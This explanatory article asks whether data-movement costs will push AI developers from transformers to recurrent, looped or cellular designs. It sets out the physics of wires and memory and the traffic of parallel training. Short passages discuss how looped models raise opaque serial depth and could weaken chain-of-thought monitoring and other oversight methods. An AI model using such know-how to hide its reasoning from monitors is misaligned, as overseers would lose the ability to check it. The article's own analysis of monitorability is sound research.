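# Will interconnect costs replace the transformer, and how much safety research would be lost?

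## The two claims, and the designs they compare

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a text, through stacked layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets each position use information from all earlier positions. Google researchers introduced the design in 2017, and it has since become the standard for large language models. Running such a model requires moving a lot of data between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units, between chips, and between machines. The wires, links and switches that carry this data are the interconnect, and using them takes energy and time beyond what the arithmetic requires.

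The cost claim is that the cost of moving data will determine which architectures succeed, and that it favours designs whose parts exchange data mostly with near neighbours or that carry a small running state instead of the whole text. The stranding claim is that a change of architecture would make part of the existing safety work unusable, so researchers would have to rebuild it. Safety researchers have built many of their methods for inspecting and overseeing models on transformers, because those were the models in use.

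### The cost claim

In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, most of them at Google, argue that transformers' all-to-all connections, and the data movement these require, determine how much energy the models use and limit the kinds of hardware that can run them. This argument motivates the paper, which is about solving puzzles, but is not one of its results. They leave open how far designs with only local connections can scale.

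Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, goes much further. Wei starts from three postulates: information travels at finite speed, the same rule applies at every place and time, and small errors die out. From these, Wei concludes that cellular automata, grids of simple units that update from their neighbours, are the inevitable form of any system that generalises without limit under physical constraints. This argument is about handling longer inputs, such as adding longer numbers, not about interconnect costs. It also moves too quickly from physics to architecture. A chip running a transformer already obeys the limit on signal speed, so attention over a long text breaks no physical law; it only takes time and energy. The claim about interconnect costs therefore depends on how much time and energy are needed.

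Hardware has shaped architecture before. Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for the way ideas that suit the available chips attract the experiments and the engineering. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) attributes the success of the transformer to this effect, because the transformer's large, regular matrix operations fit graphics processors (GPUs) unusually well.

The same pressure acts on the transformer's rivals. In *The Hyperscale Lottery*, Geens, De Schouwer and colleagues (2026) followed three generations of Mamba, a family of models that carry a fixed-size state from token to token, and found that the changes made the models better suited to cloud GPUs and worse suited to small devices. On a modelled low-power chip, the third generation took 22 per cent longer than the second to process a prompt at 880 million parameters, and 48 per cent longer at 15 million. Hardware pushed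 Mamba's architecture towards bigger matrix multiplications, not towards local designs.

Switching is also expensive. The textbook chapter *Network Architectures* calls the choice of architecture "a contract with physics" and describes it as irreversible in practice, because data pipelines, training clusters, serving systems and monitoring are all built around it. The cost claim therefore holds only if the expense of moving data exceeds both the cost of switching and whatever developers can save by adapting the transformer they have.

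### The stranding claim

The essay *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* argues that monitoring a future system's written reasoning will not work if the system does not use natural language. The LessWrong post *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* raises the concern that AI safety would "over index on LLM safety" (LLM stands for large language model). One commenter replied that state-space models, the class that includes Mamba, are "really quite similar to transformers", whereas some other proposals contain new ideas. How much safety research a change would make obsolete depends on how much the new design differs from the old one.

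Interpretability researchers have switched architectures before, and some of the earlier work carried over. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic began to reverse-engineer transformers. They found that the architecture called for a "pretty different" approach from earlier work on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and they had to develop new mathematics. But they kept the earlier work's aim and its central idea of a circuit, a small group of connected components that together carry out a recognisable step.

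Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose the cost of moving data does determine which design developers choose, and they keep some attention layers but replace the rest with a recurrence that moves less data. The cost claim would be right, yet much of the safety work might survive, because such a model can still have a stack of layers to inspect and can still write out its reasoning. Or suppose the interconnect stays affordable, and developers adopt looped transformers for a different reason. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes the attraction of running the same layers several times, which gives deeper computation without a proportionally larger model. More of the reasoning could then happen inside the model instead of in written text, and methods that depend on reading it would lose value.

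The LessWrong post is an example of the second kind. Its author's worry came from small puzzle-solving networks that seemed to learn from very little data, not from interconnect. The author estimated a chance of about 75 per cent that a compact non-transformer would match GPT-4's language ability by February 2026. One commenter put the chance at 10 per cent, and the author later judged the predictions less likely to come true.

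### One token through a transformer

When a model processes a text that ends in the token "Barack" (a token is a word or a piece of one), it first looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position in the text. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer's output stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues point out that a channel this linear is rare among neural networks, and it gives researchers one obvious place to apply interpretability tools.

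If the embedding went straight to the output, the model could learn only which token tends to follow which: after "Barack", often "Obama". Attention brings in the rest of the text. An attention layer contains several heads working side by side. At the current position a head computes a query, and at each position up to and including it a key and a value. It compares the query with every key, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, adds up the values in those proportions and writes the result into the stream. For position i the output is

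W_O × Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the stream at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and W_V and W_O are learned matrices. The weights A settle where information comes from, and the matrices settle what the head copies. If "Barack Hussein" appeared earlier in the text, a type of head that Elhage and colleagues call an induction head can find the earlier "Barack" and raise the odds of "Hussein". They found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers, since the trick needs one head to build on another's output.

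After attention comes the feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, which works on each position separately. It typically expands the vector to about four times its width, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks it again. Elhage and colleagues reported much less success in understanding this layer. This pair of layers repeats, 96 times in GPT-3. After the last pair, the unembedding converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks one, appends it to the text and runs the new token through the same layers.

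A transformer stores the keys and values of the whole text in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. It rereads this cache for every new token, and the cache grows with the text. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the Chinese developer DeepSeek about its own model, reports a cache size of 516 kilobytes per token for Meta's LLaMA-3.1 405B and 70 kilobytes for DeepSeek-V3, which compresses keys and values into a smaller vector before storing them. A single conversation of 100,000 tokens would therefore need about 52 gigabytes with the LLaMA model and 7 with DeepSeek-V3.

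The rereading also makes fetching data, rather than arithmetic, the limit on speed. When a model produces one token at a time for one user, it does little arithmetic on each number it fetches. *Network Architectures* puts GPT-2's arithmetic intensity in this mode at about 0.5 calculations per byte moved, compared with about 40 for the image network ResNet-50. Serving many users together means that each fetch of the model's weights serves all of them, but each user's cache must still be fetched separately.

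Most of a large transformer's parameters are in its feed-forward layers, and a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them for each token. It replaces a single feed-forward layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion per token; in each expert layer, a token goes to eight chosen experts and one that all tokens share. This reduces arithmetic but increases communication, because the experts are on different chips and tokens must be sent to them and the results sent back. Zhao and colleagues conclude that interconnect bandwidth sets the upper limit on how fast such a model can answer.

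Developers can tune this balance to suit their hardware while still using a transformer. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) reports a search over 1,942 architectures for small devices, in which the best share of experts to activate depended on the hardware's limits.

### The rivals

**Recurrent models.** A recurrent model carries a state of fixed size from one token to the next instead of keeping every earlier token. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the update of the previous generation, Mamba-2, as

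hₜ = αₜ hₜ₋₁ + γₜ Bₜ xₜ

The old state h shrinks by a factor α between 0 and 1, and the model adds the new input x, scaled by γ and spread over the state by B. These factors depend on the current token, so the model can learn what to keep and what to let fade. Because the new state is a linear function of the old one, the layer can also be computed as a large matrix product over the whole sequence, which resembles attention with a fading mask. This lets a chip compute all time steps together in training. Older recurrent networks did not allow this because their updates were nonlinear, and the difference explains much of the renewed interest in recurrence.

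In a **hybrid model**, some layers use full attention and the others use recurrence or a short attention window. Each layer follows the update rule for its own type. Only the full-attention layers need a cache that grows with the text, so a model with full attention in one layer out of four needs roughly a quarter of a pure transformer's cache, other things equal. Lahoti and colleagues cite large hybrids from Kimi, NVIDIA, Tencent and the Qwen team as matching pure transformers at much higher efficiency.

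**Looped transformers.** A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times per token. Le and colleagues write this as hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ), where the block F takes the hidden state from pass r and returns the state for the next pass, using the same weights each time. Some models, such as Huginn, loop only part of the stack. Huginn repeats four core layers and has separate layers for input and output. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) calculates effective depth as the number of fixed layers plus the number of looped layers times the number of loops. A 24-layer model that runs its whole stack four times therefore applies 96 layers per token, as many as GPT-3, but stores only 24.

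Looping is recurrence in depth, which is easy to mistake for recurrence over the text. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes a design in which the block performs ordinary attention over all positions within each pass, and only the hidden state connects one pass with the next. Every extra loop lengthens the chain of computation behind each token, and so increases what safety researchers call opaque serial depth, the longest chain of dependent steps that a model can take without passing through readable text.

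*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that does both. Its stack of decoder layers receives each new token along with the stack's own final output from the previous token. With 48 decoder layers, the hidden path has passed through 48,000 layer applications after 1,000 tokens. Because the update is nonlinear, the shortcut that lets Mamba process all time steps together does not directly apply, and the decoder has to process even a known prompt one token at a time. The model also keeps long-range attention, using a parallel encoder that builds a store of keys and values that grows with the text.

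**Cellular architectures.** These are networks of many similar units that exchange signals only with near neighbours. In the version by Etcheverry and colleagues, each cell of a grid looks at the 3 × 3 block around it, and a small network, the same for every cell, computes a change:

new state = old state + m × change

Here m is randomly 0 or 1, so cells update without a common clock. Information moves one cell per update. On a 9 × 9 Sudoku board, a clue in one corner needs at least eight updates to affect the opposite corner, whereas attention would need one. *TextNCA* (2026) applies the scheme to language. Each token is a cell that sees only a short window of preceding tokens, and repeated updates with a shared rule spread information beyond that window.

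### Three meanings of "local"

People call several of these designs "local" but mean different things. Locality in space means that signals travel only short distances, so the wires can be short. Locality in time means that each step needs only the state left by the previous step, not the full history. Locality in learning means that each connection adjusts using only nearby signals, without an error signal from the network's output.

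| Design | Short connections in space? | State passed step by step along the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | No, each position reads all earlier ones | No, the cache keeps every token |
| Recurrent (Mamba) | No, dense layers mix the whole vector at each step | Yes |
| Hybrid | No | In the recurrent layers |
| Looped transformer | No, each pass uses full attention | No, the state passes between loops |
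| Recurrent Looped Transformer | No | Yes, alongside a growing store |
| Cellular | Yes, in the network's layout | No, cells pass state between updates |

The energy argument supports only the spatial meaning, and only when neighbouring cells sit next to each other on the chip. Otherwise, a short connection in a diagram does not become a short wire. On an ordinary GPU, the state of a cellular network still moves to and from shared memory.

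A design that is local in time can still be slowed by data movement. *Campaign Diagrams* (2026) models Mamba-1 running its operations one after another and finds that memory bandwidth largely limits it, because the state is large and each token does little arithmetic on it. Fusing operations, so that intermediate results stay on the chip, may relieve much of this. Lahoti and colleagues similarly criticize recurrent models in general for leaving large parts of the hardware idle when they generate text. A success for Mamba is therefore weak evidence that interconnect costs favor designs that need only short wires.

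All the designs in the table are normally trained by backpropagation, which measures the error at the output and sends corrections back through the whole computation. Etcheverry and colleagues say this is also true of their cells, so the network is fully decentralised only when it runs, not while it is being trained. They mention local learning rules as future work. A cellular model trained by backpropagation might save energy in use but still need a conventional cluster for training.

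### The safety methods at stake

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, for instance to detect whether the model treats a statement as false. Steering adds a chosen vector to those activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a few active features out of many thousands, each of which researchers hope a person can name. Circuit tracing identifies which components or features influence which others as the model produces a particular output. In chain-of-thought reading, a person or another model checks the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. Behavioural tests put a model in chosen situations and record what it does, without examining its internals.

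These methods depend on the transformer to very different degrees. Circuit tracing in its original form uses the attention heads and the linear residual stream directly. Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders need a vector, which every design above supplies. However, a probe fitted to the first pass of a looped block may not work on the fourth. Reading the chain of thought works only if the important reasoning passes through text. Behavioural tests need only inputs and outputs.

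## What physics says about moving data

A circuit sends a bit along a wire by charging or discharging the wire, which takes an energy of

E = ½CV²

where C is the wire's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) and V is the change in voltage. Capacitance grows with length, and *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) derives from this that the energy per bit grows at least in proportion to distance. The energy of a multiplication has nothing to do with distance. The usual reference for comparing the two costs is a table that Horowitz published in *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)* (2014). Arithmetic has become much cheaper since then, and communication has improved more slowly.

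### The cost of a bit, from chip to rack

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said at the company's GTC conference in 2026 that one multiply-add on 4-bit numbers takes 10 femtojoules (fJ), and that fetching its data from external memory takes about 1,000 times as much energy, according to Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI*. A thousand femtojoules make one picojoule (pJ), which is a trillionth of a joule. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 150 fJ per operation for 16-bit numbers.

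Lowering numerical precision saves energy overall, but data movement then takes a larger share of the energy still used. Dally (2023) notes in the slides *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* that the energy needed to move a number falls in proportion to its length, while the energy needed for arithmetic falls with the square of its length. Halving the number of bits therefore halves the energy needed to move a number and quarters the energy needed to multiply it.

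The slides give about 100 fJ per bit per millimetre for moving data on the chip, so a 48 mm round trip on a GPU takes 4.8 pJ per bit. Dally's earlier figures, from a published debate with Vishkin (*On the Model of Computation*, 2022), work out at only about 30 fJ per bit per millimetre, with a delay of 400 picoseconds. The threefold difference gives a fair idea of how rough such numbers are. Many recent processors also join several smaller dies, called chiplets, inside one package. *CLIPGen* (2026) models the links between chiplets and estimates 0.77 pJ per bit over 30 mm in the most efficient manufacturing process, and 1.2 to 1.4 pJ in the others.

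Most AI processors keep the model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, list a current HBM4 stack at 40 watts and 1,638 gigabytes per second, which is about 3 pJ per bit. A GPU with eight such stacks would use 320 watts for memory at full speed. Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026), in *RPU*, use 3.44 pJ per bit for the previous generation. They cite earlier work which found that, when data streams from HBM, 74 per cent of the energy goes to movement inside the stack, 14 per cent to the interface and 12 per cent to opening the memory rows. Most of the energy used to read memory therefore also goes to moving data over a distance. These figures come more from models and manufacturers than from measurements. *Understanding the Power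 Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) describes measured data on real HBM chips as scarce.

Outside the package, a plain copper cable uses 5 pJ per bit and reaches about one metre at 200 gigabits per second, according to *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026). Links of ten metres or more mostly use plug-in optical modules, at about 13.5 pJ per bit.

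| Step | Energy | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 4-bit multiply-add | 0.01 pJ | – | Computer Weekly |
| 1 mm on a chip | 0.03–0.1 pJ per bit | 0.4 ns | Dally and Vishkin; Dally |
| 40 mm on a chip | 1.2–4 pJ per bit | 16 ns | Dally and Vishkin; Dally |
| 30 mm between chiplets | 0.8–1.4 pJ per bit | up to 0.33 ns in the end circuits, plus travel | *CLIPGen* |
| Read from stacked memory | 3–3.4 pJ per bit | 10–100 ns | Ma and Patterson; Adiletta and colleagues |
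| 1 m of copper in a rack | 5 pJ per bit | about 6 ns of travel | Kohli and Teissier; Dally and Vishkin |
| 10 m of fibre between racks | 13.5 pJ per bit | about 50 ns of travel, plus switches | Kohli and Teissier |

Once data leaves the chip, the energy needed to move it is no longer proportional to distance. Sending a bit through ten metres of fibre takes between three and eleven times as much energy as sending it 40 mm across a chip, although the distance is 250 times as long. Most of the energy is used at the boundaries, where the circuits at each end have to speed up the signal, clean it and correct its errors. The number of boundaries a bit crosses therefore matters much more than the distance between them.

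Measurements on real machines point the same way. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares sending data across a Cerebras processor, a single chip made from a whole silicon wafer, with sending it between two Nvidia H100 GPUs. It reports that the wafer used 34,454 times less energy per byte over 161 mm, but the printed formula for energy divides power by time instead of multiplying them, so only the direction of the result is usable. In the paper's model of serving Llama-3.1-70B, the hardware needs from 2 to 576 chips, depending on how much memory each chip has. Groq's chips, with 0.23 gigabytes each, are among the best choices for generating text, but only when the model ignores traffic between chips.

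The energy a language model uses to move data depends on how many tokens the chip processes with each weight it fetches. Fetching one 4-bit weight at 3 pJ per bit takes 12 pJ, as much as 1,200 multiply-adds at 10 fJ each. Fetching therefore takes nearly all the energy if the chip uses the weight for one token and discards it, and half if it uses the weight for 1,200 tokens at once. Adiletta and colleagues measured this effect on an H100, which needed about 1 pJ per 16-bit operation when it was busy and between 10 and 1,000 times more when it served few requests together.

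### Why wires have improved more slowly than transistors

A wire's resistance is proportional to its length divided by its cross-sectional area. Its delay grows with resistance times capacitance. Since both grow with length, the delay of a plain wire grows with the square of its length.

Suppose a new manufacturing process halves every dimension. A short wire between neighbouring gates becomes half as long with a quarter of the cross-section, so its resistance doubles and its capacitance halves. Its delay therefore stays about the same, while the transistors at either end become faster. A wire that crosses the whole chip keeps its length, so its resistance quadruples and its delay roughly quadruples too.

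Real copper wires perform worse than this arithmetic predicts. *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* (2026) describes how electrons in very thin wires scatter off surfaces and the boundaries between metal grains, which raises the metal's resistivity. Copper also needs a lining to stop it leaking into the surrounding material. *Role of surface states and band modulations in ultrathin ruthenium interconnects* (2026) explains that the lining cannot become much thinner without making the wire unreliable, so it takes up a larger share of the width as wires narrow. Closer spacing also adds capacitance between neighbouring wires. Both papers study ruthenium as a replacement because it loses less conductivity than copper at small sizes.

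Designers reduce the delay of a long wire by inserting repeaters, small amplifiers that divide the wire into short segments. If a wire is divided into ten equal segments, each has a hundredth of the original delay, so the total falls to a tenth, plus the delay of the repeaters. With repeaters at regular intervals, delay grows in proportion to length instead of its square, but the repeaters take up extra area and use extra energy.

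By Dally's figure of 400 picoseconds per millimetre, a signal in an on-chip wire travels about 120 times more slowly than light in a vacuum. Off the chip, in a thicker conductor, it covers a metre in 6 nanoseconds, which is more than half the speed of light. A 40 mm route across a processor takes 16 nanoseconds, long enough for a bit to travel 2.7 metres along a cable. Delays inside a chip come mainly from resistance and capacitance, so the speed of light has little to do with them, but it matters in a large cluster.

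Wires now cause almost as much delay as logic cells. In a conventional layout of an encryption circuit, *Omni 3D* (2024) attributes 39.6 per cent of the delay to wires and 47.2 per cent to logic cells. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

### What light changes

An optical link converts the electrical signal to light at one end and back at the other. Single-mode fibre loses under 0.3 decibels per kilometre, which is negligible inside a building, so the energy per bit barely depends on whether the link is 5 or 50 metres long. Nearly all of the energy goes into converting the signal and getting it to the converter. Kohli and Teissier attribute 3.5 pJ of a plug-in module's 13.5 pJ to getting the signal from the processor to the edge of the board.

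Placing the optics in the same package as the processor removes most of the electrical path between them. Advocates of one type of laser put current designs at about 8 pJ per bit, expect about 2 pJ with that laser, and estimate 0.75 pJ for arrays of slower lasers. The last two figures are projections. If they hold, sending a bit across a room could take less energy than reading it from the memory beside the processor does now.

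Optical links help much less with delay. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a metre through glass, hardly better than a signal in copper. Dally said at GTC that communication makes up most of the delay once Nvidia tunes a system for fast answers, Computer Weekly reports. The company is experimenting with routers that run at 200 instead of 400 gigabits per second, so that they don't need signal processing or error correction. It wants to bring the delay of each router below 50 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel ten metres through fibre. Ma and Patterson likewise argue that delay matters more than bandwidth when a model generates text, because the chips exchange small messages very often.

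Hardware designers can also shorten the distance data travels to and from memory. Ma and Patterson estimate that computing in the bottom layer of a memory stack would cut the power used for memory access by a factor of two to three. Adiletta and colleagues modelled a smaller HBM stack with shorter internal wires and got 1.45 pJ per bit, less than half today's figure, though at 1.81 times the price per gigabyte. These changes would benefit transformers at least as much as rival architectures, since they shorten the wires in the hardware without changing the model.

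### How distance grows with size

Better engineering can reduce the energy or time needed to move data one millimetre, but it cannot keep all the processing units close together as their number grows. If each unit, with its memory, occupies a square one millimetre wide, N units fill a square with sides of √N millimetres, and the longest distance, from corner to corner, is √2 × √N millimetres. If each unit is instead a cube one millimetre wide, N units fill a cube with sides of ∛N millimetres, and the longest distance is √3 × ∛N millimetres. The average distance between two randomly chosen units also grows as √N in the square and ∛N in the cube, with smaller constants.

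With 10,000 units, the flat arrangement is 100 mm wide and the solid one is about 21.5 mm wide. With 1,000,000 units, they are 1,000 mm and 100 mm wide. A hundredfold increase in units therefore multiplies distances by 10 in the flat arrangement and by about 4.6 in the solid one.

If the number of units grows 100-fold and each sends one message to a randomly chosen partner, there are 100 times as many messages and each travels further on average. Total wire energy therefore grows 1,000-fold when the units are laid out in a plane and about 464-fold when they fill a solid. If units send messages only to their neighbours, the total grows 100-fold, in proportion to the number of units. This difference is the main physical argument for local designs, and it does not depend on the technology used.

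Wires also take up space, which makes hard cases worse. According to *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space* (2024), a flat layout that can accommodate any network of N units, each with only a few connections, needs an area of order N² and wires of length of order N. In three dimensions, a volume of order N^(3/2) and wires of length of order √N are enough. For the hardest networks, the hundredfold increase in units would then lengthen the longest wires a hundredfold on a flat chip and tenfold in a three-dimensional one.

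Heat also limits building upwards, because it leaves through the surface, and the surface of a cube of N units grows only as N^(2/3). With 100 times as many units at the same power each, each square millimetre of surface must carry away 4.6 times as much heat. Ma and Patterson name cooling as a main difficulty of stacking logic and memory, and suggest running the logic at a lower clock speed and voltage. Current processors are nearly flat, so the square root is the more realistic guide for them.

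### Thompson's bound

Distance is one constraint and the width of the channel is another. Thompson (1979), in *Area-Time Complexity for VLSI*, proved a lower limit on what a chip needs to compute a discrete Fourier transform, which splits a signal of N samples into its frequencies:

A × T² > N² / 16

Here, A is the chip's area, in units of the smallest feature, and T is the time taken. Thompson (1980), in *A Complexity Theory for VLSI*, strengthened the bound to AT² ≥ c N² log² N for some constant c, and gave a more general version that also covers sorting.

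Such bounds come from dividing a chip of area A into two halves, each holding half of the problem. The cut is about √A long, and because wires have a minimum width, at most about √A of them can cross it. In time T they carry at most √A × T bits. If the task requires I bits to pass from one half to the other, then √A × T ≥ I, and squaring both sides gives AT² ≥ I². In an N-point Fourier transform, every output depends on every input, so I grows at least in proportion to N.

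Going from 10,000 samples to 1,000,000 multiplies N² by 10,000. A chip with 100 times the area would need at least ten times as long, whatever its design.

The bound covers every algorithm on every flat chip, including cellular networks. A local design cannot avoid it, because I is a property of the function the chip computes. A developer can, however, look for a different function that does the same job with less communication. A trained transformer and a trained recurrent network compute different functions, but both may predict text well. If one needs far fewer bits to cross the cut, the bound permits a smaller or faster chip for it. Thompson's mathematics doesn't show whether such a function exists for language, because that depends on language itself.

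### Rent's rule

In the 1960s E. F. Rent, an IBM employee, noticed a regularity in how many connections a block of circuitry needs to the outside:

connections = a × gᵇ

Here g is the number of gates in the block, a is a scale factor, and b, the Rent exponent, lies between 0 and 1, usually between 0.5 and 0.8 for ordinary circuits. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, a study of the fruit fly, describes the rule as an empirical observation, not derived from theory, that has some scatter but holds roughly over many orders of magnitude.

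The exponent b measures how local the wiring is. In a flat grid where each cell connects only to its neighbours, the number of connections leaving a block is proportional to the block's perimeter, which grows as the square root of the number of cells inside, so b is 0.5. If every cell had its own wire to every other, the number of connections leaving a small block would grow in proportion to the number of cells inside, and b would be close to 1.

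With an exponent of 0.7, a block with 100 times as many gates needs 25 times as many outside connections, but its perimeter is only 10 times as long. The designer has to add layers of wiring, spread the gates out or let signals queue. If the block were a three-dimensional solid, its surface would grow 21.5-fold, nearly as much as the number of connections.

Every wire adds to a chip's cost, yet chips still have a higher Rent exponent than a pure grid. *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* found that the human brain and the nervous system of a small worm also follow Rent's rule. Their wiring is more complex than a purely local layout would need, and longer as a result. This suggests that useful systems tend to have many short connections and some long ones. The evidence is only suggestive for AI, because circuit boards and worms don't have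 to predict text.

### When locality pays

In a network with only local connections, information that one part needs from a distant part still has to cover the whole distance in small steps. So even though moving data farther takes more resources, such a network won't necessarily have an advantage.

Dally's round figures are 100 fJ per millimetre to send a bit along a wire and 50 fJ per access to a small local memory. A direct 40 mm wire therefore uses 4 pJ per bit. If the bit instead passes through cells 1 mm apart, each of which writes it to memory and reads it out again, the stops add another 4 pJ, for a total of 8 pJ. With cells 0.1 mm apart, there are 400 stops and the total is 44 pJ. A plain register would use far less, about 1 fJ per stop, but it only forwards the bit. A cell in a cellular network reads its state and runs its update rule every time, which uses energy and delays the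 message.

Relaying data would save energy if the energy a wire uses grew faster than its length. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* cites earlier studies and models energy as distance to a power between 1 and 3, but other evidence gives little support to the upper part of that range. *CLIPGen* finds that energy in its most economical designs is almost proportional to reach, and beyond the package, energy grows more slowly than distance. Repeaters also already divide long wires into short ones, which requires no change to the model.

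What a local design can save depends on how many bits need to travel far. Let f be the share of bits that must go a long distance L, while the rest go a short distance s. With a cost e per millimetre, the average cost per bit is

e × [(1 − f) × s + f × L]

If short-range traffic travels s = 1 mm and long-range traffic travels L = 40 mm, a system in which 1 per cent of the traffic is long-range uses about 29 times less wire energy than one that sends everything 40 mm. The factor falls to about 8 when 10 per cent is long-range and about 2 when 50 per cent is. These figures leave out the energy used for relaying, which would reduce the saving further.

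In a favourable case from Dally and Vishkin, Dally considers a large table spread over 16 chips with 256 cores each. If each core adds up the roughly 256,000 numbers in its own memory and forwards only the sum, the job takes 354 times less energy than if threads and data are placed at random. Addition suits this method especially well because each core reduces its numbers to one before sending anything. The saving also comes from placing data well on fairly ordinary hardware, which people who run transformers can do too.

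In reply, Vishkin accepts that designers should count the distance data travels for accelerators and specialised routines, but he objects to imposing this on general programming. He sees the shortage of people able to write parallel software as the bigger problem there. Running a language model is a highly specialised routine, so his objection has limited force here. It does apply to research on new architectures, because each one needs its own efficient software.

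Distance in the text is also different from distance on the chip. A transformer fetches the keys and values of a token 50,000 places back from the same memory as those of a token five places back, using roughly the same energy per bit.

### How much long-range exchange language needs

The most direct evidence concerns mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing tells you about another. *L²M* (2025) divides a stretch of text into two adjacent blocks and estimates the mutual information between them, which grows as a power of the text's length. If the exponent were one half, for example, making the text 100 times longer would multiply the mutual information by 10.

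This quantity corresponds closely to I in the argument behind Thompson's bound, because a system that reads the first half of a text and must predict the second as well as possible has to carry at least that many bits from one half to the other. A state of fixed size will therefore be too small at some text length, although for a large state that length may be very long. If the quantity grows more slowly than the text, a model could still keep much less than the whole text. The estimates use language models to approximate the true statistics of text, so they also miss whatever those models miss.

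An older dispute concerns a related measure, the information shared by two single symbols a given distance apart. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) examines the works of Shakespeare and the Wall Street Journal and doubts the earlier claim that this information decays as a power law. The paper accepts that long-range correlation in text is real but questions how it is measured. Its criticism does not directly apply to the result for whole blocks.

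Transformers move far more data than this minimum. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, but Zhao and colleagues report that LLaMA-3.1 405B caches 516 kilobytes per token, or about 4 million bits. Much of that is stored intermediate work. The gap leaves plenty of room for compression, and DeepSeek has already closed part of it with a smaller cache, without giving up attention.

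There seems to be no comparable measurement for reasoning, and simple examples give mixed evidence. When adding two long numbers, each position needs only the carry from its neighbour, yet in 999,999 + 1 the carry travels the whole length of the number. Line 400 of a proof may need an assumption from line 3. The assumption is very little information, but at line 3 nobody knows which later step will need it. A local network then has to keep passing along every line that might matter, or send a request back and wait for the answer.

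## Calculated limits on training and serving large models

The limits that interconnects place on AI depend on the cost of moving each bit and on how many bits a model moves, when, and over which links. In training, this traffic depends on how developers divide the work among chips. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, often several million tokens, and makes predictions (the forward pass). A backward pass then computes the gradient, the direction in which to adjust each weight, and the optimiser updates the weights before the next batch.

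### Four ways to divide the work

With data parallelism, several copies of the model each process a different share of the batch. At the end of each step, they add up their gradients in an all-reduce, where every chip contributes its numbers and receives the total. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) show in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that each chip must receive about two numbers for every number in the total, unless the network switches do some of the adding.

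Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix among several chips. Each chip then has only part of every sum, so the chips must combine results after every one or two matrix multiplications. Because this traffic is so frequent, developers keep it on the fastest links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, according to *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a plainer account of the same work from Erdil's research institute, Epoch AI.

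Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few consecutive layers. Each chip sends the next only one vector per token, but later chips must wait for earlier ones. If a whole batch went through eight stages in one piece, each chip would be idle seven-eighths of the time. Engineers split the batch into microbatches so that all the stages can work at once. With 32 microbatches, the idle share falls to 7/39, or 18 per cent, and newer schedules can remove it. Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over different chips.

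| Split | What chips exchange | How often | Numbers received per step | Falcon-180B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients | Once per step | 2P(D − 1) | 23 trillion |
| Tensor | Partial results | In every layer | 4bLw(T − 1) | 115 trillion |
| Pipeline | One vector per token | Between stages | 2bw(S − 1) | 0.7 trillion |
| Expert | One vector per token | Between layers | 2bw(L − 1)(1 − 1/E) | none |

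P is the number of parameters, b the number of tokens in a batch, L the number of layers and w the width of the vector. D is the number of copies, T the number of chips that share each matrix, S the number of stages and E the number of groups of experts. The last column applies the formulas to Falcon-180B, which its developers trained on 4,096 GPUs with D = 64, T = 8 and S = 8. The column uses Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures of 4.2 million tokens per batch and a width of 12,288, and assumes 80 layers.

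Developers combine the methods because each one creates more traffic the further they extend it. In large clusters they can also cut each matrix along both dimensions, so that tensor traffic grows only with the square root of T. If network traffic were the only concern, the best plan for a cluster with 16 times as many chips would use twice as many copies, twice as many stages and four times as many chips per matrix.

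### Why larger runs use chips less efficiently

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simplify the network to a stack of blocks with two weight matrices each, because such blocks do most of the arithmetic in a transformer. They leave out the part of attention that compares positions. They assume that a training run lasts three months, that no chip fails and that developers use 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found makes the best use of computing power.

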